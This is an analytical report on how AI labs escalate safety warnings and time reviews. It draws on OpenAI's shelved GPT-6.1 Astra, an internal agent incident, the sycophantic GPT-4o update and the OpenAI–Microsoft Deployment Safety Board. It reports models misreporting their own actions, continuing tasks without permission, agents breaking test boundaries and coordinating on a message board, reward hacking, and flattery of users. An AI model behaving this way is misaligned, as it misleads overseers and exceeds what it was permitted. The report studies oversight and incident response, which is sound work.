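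A later warning at OpenAI had a different result. Researchers raised concerns about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission.

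So OpenAI can act on a warning even if that means giving up a launch. Several things made this easier here. The concern came with test results that researchers could compare with the previous model's. The company was also already preparing for a formal release decision, whereas the internal model tested in July faced no comparable decision. And OpenAI had just spent a summer under heavy criticism. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better escalation and how much from executives becoming more willing to listen.

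### Comparisons with the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an older and deadlier example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the freezing weather forecast would make the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints too stiff to work. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The senior NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead had not heard that the engineers objected.

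Both failures at OpenAI have a counterpart here, though at different levels. Middle managers heard the engineers' warning and overruled it, and the people above them never learned of the warning.

A presidential commission criticised the managers for keeping the dispute to themselves. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules about what to report upwards. Once Thiokol changed its recommendation, they considered the question settled at their level. Her conclusion is more worrying than a finding of misconduct, because replacing the managers would not have fixed the problem.

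Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps knowledge from decision-makers without anyone intending it. Specialists divide up the work and can't easily judge one another's evidence. Each level condenses what it passes to the next. Formal reports have set categories, and a doubt that fits none of them tends to be left out.

Structural secrecy describes the first week of July at OpenAI well. Two groups of staff already knew about the message board, the leaders did not, and no published evidence suggests that anyone hid it from them. This is consistent with OpenAI's observation that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. The explanation warrants some caution, though, because a company would prefer one that blames nobody in particular. To test it properly, an investigator would need the June incident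 record, the list of people who received it, and whatever the leaders read before the restart.

Structural secrecy does not explain the emails. Those went to senior executives, who understood them well enough to refuse.

Vaughan's other well-known idea is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept what its own standards had treated as a fault. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When hot gas damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. After that, they saw further damage as more of what they had already accepted. Each decision was defensible given the one before, and by 1985 damaged O-rings had become common.

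The advice on 27 June resembles this, but it was a single judgement, which is not enough to show normalisation. Vaughan described one community of engineers making similar decisions over several years, whereas OpenAI's warnings arrived over less than two months and, as far as outsiders can tell, mostly went to different people.

A better candidate explanation is OpenAI's longer experience with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task as its designers meant. The company has studied this kind of cheating for about a decade. It reports that most cases consist of finding answers on public websites or in a software project's history, and that shortcuts are sometimes what a developer wants from an agent. Staff who had seen thousands of such cases might easily have taken forbidden internet access for another. This is an inference that interviews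 with the May team and the June responders could confirm or refute.

A team can also see a danger and keep quiet. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees withhold concerns when they share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Managers encourage this belief, often unintentionally, if they fear criticism, assume that they know best or treat disagreement as disloyalty. Companies run by such managers tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to report bad news upwards. The article proposed this theory but did not test it on data.

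The two employees who wrote the emails spoke up, as did the staff who, AsiaOne reported, had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board for years. Two employees told the *New York Times* that colleagues had been raising concerns about test safety for months, and that OpenAI either disregarded them or acted very slowly. People who see that happen may reasonably decide to stay silent because their own warning isn't worth the trouble. It is not known whether this affected the team in May.

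Fear of raising safety concerns became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers their argument that the firings will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

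The dismissals came after the break-in, so they cannot explain it. Under Morrison and Milliken's theory, they could still cause silence even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues act on what they believe happened. A company may have to enforce its confidentiality rules against someone who is also a critic. It would help if someone outside the critic's chain of command reviewed the evidence before the dismissal.

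### How much of this is hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely than people who don't. Readers of the timeline know how it ends, but the responders in June saw one alert among others. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If hundreds did, the responders' advice looks ordinary. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight".

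The objection is strongest for the May sighting. Somebody saw odd behaviour in one part of a large research operation, and it had not yet led to any known harm. But the internet access was forbidden at the time, so staff could see that an agent had broken a rule without knowing what would happen later. They might reasonably have been unsure how much it mattered.

The objection is weaker by 27 June, because responders knew that agents were using the server to get into other parts of the network. It is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI had found a serious compromise and had reason to ask how it began, whether anything like it had happened before and what the agents had been doing on the server. Asking those questions before resuming would have been normal practice after a human break-in. Taking a few days to answer them would probably have brought the June findings to the leaders'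 attention.

### Adding a second route

Warnings can often fail to get through even when everyone is fairly conscientious. As an invented example, suppose a warning has to pass through four people, such as a team lead, an on-call responder, a head of incident response and an executive. If each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, which doesn't suggest great carelessness, only about 41% of warnings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) get through all four.

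Under the same assumptions, two separate warnings would both fail about 35% of the time, so the loss of two warnings is not enough to conclude that an organisation is unusually bad at passing them on.

Now suppose that the person who sees the problem can also warn the decision-maker directly, and that this warning gets through half the time, independently of the ordinary chain. Both routes fail 59% × 50% ≈ 30% of the time, so the decision-maker is warned the other 70%. The chain alone would do equally well only if each of its four people passed on about 92% of warnings. Removing one of the four levels would raise the share of warnings that get through the chain from 41% to only 51%.

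The advantage of a second route depends heavily on the two routes failing for different reasons. A warning that a team lead finds unconvincing may also fail to convince whoever answers the hotline. If the direct channel works only one time in five when the chain has failed, the warning's overall chance of getting through is 53%. If both routes lead to the same executive and that executive has already decided to keep to the schedule, the second route adds nothing.

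An outside researcher's experience shows why an unofficial route can matter. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' private conversations on a compromised device. He told the *New York Times* that his report to OpenAI's official programme went unanswered for a long time. The report reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at the company, according to 杨. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Pusateri responded to such complaints by saying that the company acts as soon as it receives a researcher's report.

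Wardle had the contacts to get around a stalled process. A new employee on a training team probably wouldn't, so a lab needs to publish the direct route and make it normal to use. The lab also needs somebody to answer the messages, because a channel that delivers hundreds of them unsorted to one executive will soon work much less than half the time.

### OpenAI's four repairs

OpenAI announced four changes to how it handles misbehaving models. It described some as already made and others as changes it "will" make, so some may not yet be in force.

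It is writing severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and the response each requires. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The May sighting would have matched at least one of these and the June alert at least two. Neither group would have needed to judge how important the behaviour was, which people found hardest. The list would not have helped with behaviour that nobody saw, and it will not cover kinds of behaviour that nobody has thought of.

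Agents in hacking tests try to get around boundaries all the time, so a trigger that counts every attempt could fire constantly. OpenAI can reduce the number of attempts by removing impossible tasks, which give agents a major reason to look for another way. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test involved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may just be very hard, though, and those are useful for measuring what a new model can do.

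An escalation protocol will govern what happens after a monitor or an employee spots behaviour that meets a trigger. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

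This would have helped most with the May sighting, which could have reached the security team more than a month before the June alert. It would probably also have shortened the five and a half hours on 19 July. Its effect on 27 June is harder to predict. The responders confirmed that the activity was real, so the alert was not false, and on a literal reading they would have had to pause. But a responder could also decide that an alert is false because a hacking test explains it. OpenAI needs to state that an explanation doesn't make an alert false unless it also shows that the activity stayed within its limits.

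The 30-minute rule delays less testing when responders can clear more of the false alarms in time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 severe alerts in a month, two of them real, and that responders clear 80 of the 98 false ones within half an hour. They then pause the other 20 runs, 18 of them unnecessarily. If each pause delays testing by a day, the company loses nine days of testing for every real problem it stops. That seems preferable to what happened in July, when OpenAI shut down all work on a family of models and began rebuilding part of its research systems.

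The greater harm may be that false alarms make responders less attentive. If nine pauses in ten are unnecessary, staff will come to expect the same of the next one, which is how normalisation of deviance starts. Colleagues whose work they have interrupted will also put pressure on them. A lab should therefore record what each false alarm looked like and use the records to improve the monitor. If it raises the alert threshold in response to complaints, someone without a deadline to meet should check which past incidents the new threshold would have missed.

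The third change is to specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff. OpenAI notes that recognising these problems can take expertise in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. On 27 June an alignment researcher might have found the agents' messages to one another more alarming than the port sweeps that set off the alert. If the same person had been present on 5 July, they could have told the leaders about the board. Involving more people does not guarantee this, and each false alarm now interrupts several teams. A lab could limit the interruptions by calling one person from each team first and the rest only if one of them is worried.

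OpenAI also promises to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts would have mattered most in July. If a named person had needed to approve the restart, they would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing, and there would now be a record of the answer. But requiring approval would not have supplied the missing facts, and someone who knew only about the damaged server might have approved the restart in good faith.

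False alarms can also cause longer delays if only a senior person may approve a restart, because a run paused by mistake has to wait until that person is available. It makes sense to let any responder pause a run and to let a duty manager restart it after a confirmed false alarm. Restarts after a real incident are rare enough to wait for someone more senior, who should have to read the earlier reports about the same system before approving one.

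None of the four changes would clearly have altered the answer to the two employees' emails. The employees were concerned about how OpenAI ran its tests in general, so no particular behaviour would have set off a trigger, and the people who rejected the concern already had the authority to decide. Clearer decision rights might even have confirmed that authority. An executive who rejects this kind of warning should have to give a written reason that addresses the risk, and the employee should be able to send the warning and the reason to someone who is not responsible for the release date.

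## Giving a review enough time before the decision

The release date usually determines how long reviewers have. A warning that reaches the right executive just before a launch may do no good, because nobody has time to check whether it is correct.

### The order of work before a release

Developers first have to settle on the version of the model they intend to release and stop changing it. Testers then measure what that version can do and how it behaves. Somebody has to interpret the results, for instance by working out whether a low score on a hacking test means the model can't hack or the test was faulty. Engineers add safeguards against the dangers the tests revealed, and testers try to get past those safeguards. Nobody should approve the release until these steps are finished.

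Staff can do some of this work while the model is still in training, such as writing tests and building safeguards against dangers they already expect. But they can't interpret the results until the tests have run, so a late start shortens the last steps the most.

The simplest way to save time is to run fewer tests, but this makes rare problems easy to miss. Suppose a model deceives its user in one task out of every 500. A team that runs 200 tasks has a 33% chance of seeing this at least once, while a team that runs 1,000 has an 86% chance. A company with enough computers can run all 1,000 at once, so a short schedule doesn't have to mean fewer tests. The work people do is harder to speed up. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that longer periods let outside evaluators design tests for the particular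 model, fix faulty ones and run them again.

Testing an earlier version also saves time, because the tests can start before training ends. The results apply to the final model only if later training doesn't change the tested behaviour, and developers can't always predict whether it will.

When a lab sets a launch date before testing begins, the tests have to fit whatever time remains, and a tester who finds something worrying in the last week has to argue for breaking a promise to customers. OpenAI executives gave the release schedule as their reason for rejecting two employees' concerns about monitoring.

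Reviewers who see the results only after approval are in an even weaker position. They will probably need stronger evidence to withdraw a model than they would have needed to delay it, because customers will have started to depend on it.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but sometimes had less than a week for newer models, which one current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a summary on a personal website, adds that testers often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the final one. When a journalist asked about the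 report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which describes what OpenAI tests for. That is separate from how long the tests take.

Some reduction in testing time since GPT-4 was reasonable, because a company that has tested several models can reuse much of what it built for the first. Such reuse explains a fall from six months to several weeks better than a fall to a few days.

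At the start of 2026, outside testers' time still ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days, Charnock and colleagues found. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside organisations rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and the developer decides how much access they get. Developers have some reason to keep the period short. Charnock and colleagues note that staff have to supervise the testers, a long evaluation can interfere with the release schedule, and deeper access makes leaks more likely. Internal testing can be just as brief, as with OpenAI's few days of testing Astra.

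In the autumn of 2026, the British institute risked getting no time with new American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models, and noted that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit one. The labs' schedules were apparently not the reason, since the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a *Telegraph* report of 11 October that the administration had reversed this request. A lab that relies on an outside tester therefore needs a plan for losing that tester at short notice.

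More time for review at the end of development would not solve every problem. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the lab with the same access as employees. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, and a later one investigated a particular incident. Both were short, narrow in scope and involved only a few people, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), but the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to hosting more.

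Apollo's complaint seems to conflict with the one about earlier versions, since Apollo wants tests sooner and the other group wants them on the finished model. A lab needs both, because tests during training protect the lab and anyone its agents can reach, while tests of the final version protect the people who will use it.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. The company has published two accounts, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both contain admissions that reflect badly on the company, though no outsider appears to have checked them.

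During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. For this update, the company added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favor answers that agree with the user. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

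Before launch, the results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users trying to cause direct harm. No test before launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

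Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Whoever made the decision trusted the favourable numbers over this hunch, which OpenAI now says was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

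In its brief account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback. It mentions only in the longer account that testers had doubts before the launch. With that detail, the failure looks more like the result of overruling a warning than of an unforeseeable flaw.

Haste may not have caused the mistake. Neither account gives the length of the review or mentions a tester asking for more time, and OpenAI had the results before it decided. Another week of the same automated tests would presumably have produced the same good scores. OpenAI should have paused to find a way to measure what made the testers uneasy. Staff could probably have done this in days by writing a few hundred conversations in which a user describes a rash plan, then comparing how often the old and new versions encouraged it.

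OpenAI changed its approval rule afterwards. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and poor personality, and to act on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and an optional "alpha" stage for interested users to try a model early and comment on it. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over its dishonesty, fits the new rule.

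OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers is enough to stop a launch. If one tester's discomfort can cancel a launch, the company will cancel a great many, but if all the testers have to agree, an update like April's might well go out again. A sensible compromise would be to hold the launch for a short investigation of fixed length whenever any tester raises a concern.

### Reasons to move quickly

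A few days of public use revealed what the review had missed. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, which is a reasonable argument for releasing models gradually after a fairly short review. A company can start with a small share of users, watch for problems and expand if it finds none.

Gradual release works best when the company can undo the harm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once they are out. The company also has to measure the right thing. The A/B test was itself a small release, but its result was misleading because it measured mainly whether people liked the model. There must also be enough time between stages to notice problems. OpenAI went from the first users to all of them within two days and recognised the problem two days after that. If it had held the release at 5%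 of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have been exposed instead of 500 million.

Automated testing is probably the best answer to the objection that a few days is too short for a review. Computers can repeat thousands of tests overnight whenever the model changes, which removes much of the reason for relying on test results from an earlier version. But automated tests find only what somebody thought to look for, so labs should give some of the time they save to the people who interpret the results and try the model themselves.

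Delay can also lead to deaths. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), even though the essay called for slower progress. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, holding back AI as a whole for a month would mean many preventable deaths. The argument is much weaker for a single release, since a chatbot's new personality can wait a week without delaying any cure.

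As a rough rule, another week of testing is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a serious mistake, multiplied by the harm of that mistake, exceeds the loss from waiting a week. If an extra week would catch such a mistake in one release out of 50, the harm has to be more than 50 times the loss from the delay. Many small updates wouldn't meet this standard, but a model that might help someone build a biological weapon usually would, because the possible harm is so large. The calculation is difficult because the company has to estimate the chance before it has done the testing.

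### When models arrive faster than reviewers can finish

A lab can allow enough time for each review and still fall behind. Suppose a new model needs review every two weeks, starting today, and one team takes three weeks to review each one. Each model then waits a week longer for its review to start than the one before it, and after a year the team has finished only 17 of 26 reviews.

Nobody in this example is slow or careless, but executives have a better excuse each week to release something before its review. The table compares some possible solutions. For the arrangement that sorts models by risk, it assumes the first and fourth models are the risky ones.

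| Arrangement | Reviews finished after 12 weeks | Longest wait before a review starts | Reviewers' spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, three weeks each | 4 of 6 | 4 weeks so far, and growing | None |
| Two teams, three weeks each | 5 of 6, the last due a week later | No wait | 25% |
| One team, two weeks each | 6 of 6 | No wait | None |
| One team, three weeks for risky models and one for the rest | 6 of 6 | 1 week | 17% |
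| One team, three weeks each, no release without review, newest model first | 4 of 6, with 2 dropped | 1 week | None |

A second team solves the problem without weakening any review. The teams need its spare time for when a test breaks or a result needs a second look, though it may look wasteful to a finance department. But qualified reviewers are scarce, and a second team may not be enough for long. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Faster improvement doesn't necessarily mean more models, but if it led to a new model every week, two teams would finish reviewing seven of the 12 that arrived in 12 weeks, and the lab would need a third team.

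Cutting every review to two weeks costs nothing and works on paper, but it leaves no slack in the schedule. If one review overruns by a week, every later model is a week late until somebody cuts another review short. It also removes as much checking from the most dangerous model as from the least dangerous.

Sorting by risk avoids that. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar for outside testers, with basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for models with a step-change in ability. But somebody has to sort the models before testing them. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o to be a "fairly subtle update" and later concluded that no launch is small. Reviewers therefore need to be able to extend the one-week review into a full one. In the example, one extension adds two weeks and uses up all the spare time.

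A hold on releases gives executives a reason to hire more reviewers, because a backlog then delays the company's releases instead of putting its users at risk, though it doesn't help the current reviewers work faster. The hold is less disruptive if the team always reviews the newest model and drops any that a later one has replaced. The lab then releases a fully reviewed model every three weeks, when it might have released a partly reviewed one every two, which is a small loss for most customers. The hold has to cover internal deployment as well, or staff will go on using the dropped models without any review.

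### Waiting on purpose

Some waiting is deliberate. In November, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company should slow down without stopping. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News reported that he also said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

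*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also introduce an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He hopes to prevent a runaway process in which models build ever better models without human involvement.

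Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive.

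| Measure | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
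| 60-to-90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

These estimates all come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so they are not independent. Lifland stresses that the waiting-period figures are medians of wide ranges, and thinks the two to three days for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The order of the results is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because a waiting period recurs with every model, while a delay to one training run happens once and research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use better methods. Gould and Bostock explain that even a recurring waiting period gains less time than one might expect, because researchers carry on with the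 best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

A delay can therefore be well worth having for the checking it allows, even if it does almost nothing to slow AI down. Anthropic's security staff get at least 42 days to protect the weights before the next model exists, but dangerous capabilities reach everyone else only two or three days later than they otherwise would.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" compared with the few months that usually separate American labs. That comparison measures how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race. It shows that the company was willing to give something up, but not how much safer the delay made anyone.

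Critics mostly judge the measures by how much time they gain for the world. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless, and he thinks the labs should stop. Lifland welcomes the waiting period as practice, but believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei hoped in his September essay to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait provides about four months.

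There is also some doubt about how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought someone would soon blow the whistle on a sham delay. Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision would settle the question, and evaluators working inside the company could check it without publishing it.

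The 14-day wait has different weaknesses as a review. The promise restricts only one use of the model, so staff could use it for other work from the first day. The wait also ends after a fixed period rather than when a condition is met, so researchers may start using the model on the fifteenth day even if the testers have found something they don't understand.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, proposes a stricter rule. A developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many agents working together, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could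 release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The fingerprint makes it hard to test one version and deploy another, and the rule covers nearly all internal use. But a developer could still file the fingerprint and leave the model untested until the waiting period ended. A lab could prevent this by ending the wait only after the minimum number of days has passed and the reviewers have confirmed in writing that they have read the results and have no unresolved concerns.

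## Deciding whether a review is required

A waiting period protects people only from models that someone has decided to hold back, and a review starts only after someone judges that a change is important enough to need one. The change might be a new model, an extra feature, a test with a few thousand users or a new tool for the company's own engineers. The judgement may take a minute in a chat channel, and the person making it often wants to get on with the work.

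A lab that skips the review of something dangerous may see no sign of the mistake until the harm occurs, whereas people waiting for a release complain if the lab reviews something harmless. The lab may also have no record of the decision to skip the review, since staff open a file when a review begins and have little reason to open one otherwise.

Deciding whether a change needs review can matter more than the quality of the review. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff send 80% of risky changes for review and the reviewers find the problem in 90% of those. The lab then catches 72% of its problems. Hiring better reviewers who find 99% would raise that to only 79%, while sending the original reviewers 95% of the risky changes would raise it to about 86%.

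People tend to give one of five reasons for skipping a review. All of them are sometimes right.

| Reason | When it is reasonable | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| It is a minor update | The new version differs little from the last one that reviewers saw | Many other small changes since then |
| It is a limited test | Few people take part, they know it is a test, and staff are watching | Participants may have less protection than customers |
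| It is a partner's product | The partner has done an equivalent review | Each company may assume the other did it |
| The lawyers say it isn't necessary | The only question is what a law or contract requires | The model may still be dangerous |
| It is not for release | A few researchers use the model in isolation | Hundreds of staff may come to rely on it |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Some of the best-known disputes about such reasons concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in response to the British government's request for AI companies' safety policies. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment" in another product. They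 set up the process in 2021 and had used it on several models, including GPT-4.

This scope is broad, and it doesn't exempt a partner's product. But a model's abilities determined whether the DSB would review it, and measuring those abilities was part of the review, so somebody had to estimate them first. That is easy for a large new model, which everyone expects to cross the threshold. For an added feature or a revised version of an existing model, the estimate could determine whether the DSB ever saw it.

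According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey drew on insiders' accounts, so this is weaker evidence than a document or sworn testimony, but it is specific enough to check against the DSB's records.

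The status of the other two enhancements at the time is unclear. If the DSB had rejected them, Altman's statement hid a refusal. If it was still considering them, he may have been describing the result he expected. If nobody had submitted them, someone had presumably decided that they didn't need a review, perhaps because they thought the approval of GPT-4 covered its features. A director who hears only that the DSB has approved something can't tell these situations apart. A dated approval naming each enhancement would have settled the matter.

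The same summary reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and that Altman failed to tell the directors. Microsoft may have been testing the chatbot it later launched in Bing. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months* dates public testing of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, to November 2022. The country and the timing fit, but they don't prove it was the same test.

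Semafor quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and that what it learned had informed the new Bing. That test began before the DSB existed, so the statement doesn't establish whether the later test had approval.

A release can harm users even if the company calls it a test. Suppose a chatbot does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, and a company tries it on 1% of a service that handles a million conversations a day. The test then covers 10,000 conversations daily, and there is a 63% chance that the harm occurs on the first day. This is a good reason to run a small test before a large launch, provided that somebody is watching and can act on what they see. After Microsoft launched its chatbot in February 2023, it behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited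 them to five turns. Windows Central reported that users had already run into similar problems in November 2022. If so, the test exposed people to the problems without preventing them at launch.

The partnership made it easier to miss a review, because staff at either company could assume the other had asked the DSB. OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft's product teams, but they could have insisted that OpenAI attach a condition to each model it handed over. The condition could, for example, require whoever used the model to quote a DSB approval number before giving anyone outside the two companies access to it.

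### An exemption attributed to the lawyers

Another DSB case comes from the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The federal court in Oakland, California, heard her video deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), which relays a court report by The Verge.

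Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her as saying she confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". The quote doesn't show what Kwon told her. He may have thought the model needed a review, or he may have given no opinion. He could also have given a qualified opinion that Altman simplified without deliberately lying, though Murati evidently thought otherwise.

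The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for OpenAI's independent directors. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him about that section under oath on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Sutskever said he hadn't spoken to Kwon about "the Turbo matter". He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

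The memo and the testimony both rest on Murati's account. Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from her and that he had believed what she told him. The memo does show that she was making this complaint in 2023, before Musk's lawsuit and before she co-founded a rival AI company, so she didn't invent it for the trial. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, so simply wanting him gone is an unlikely motive.

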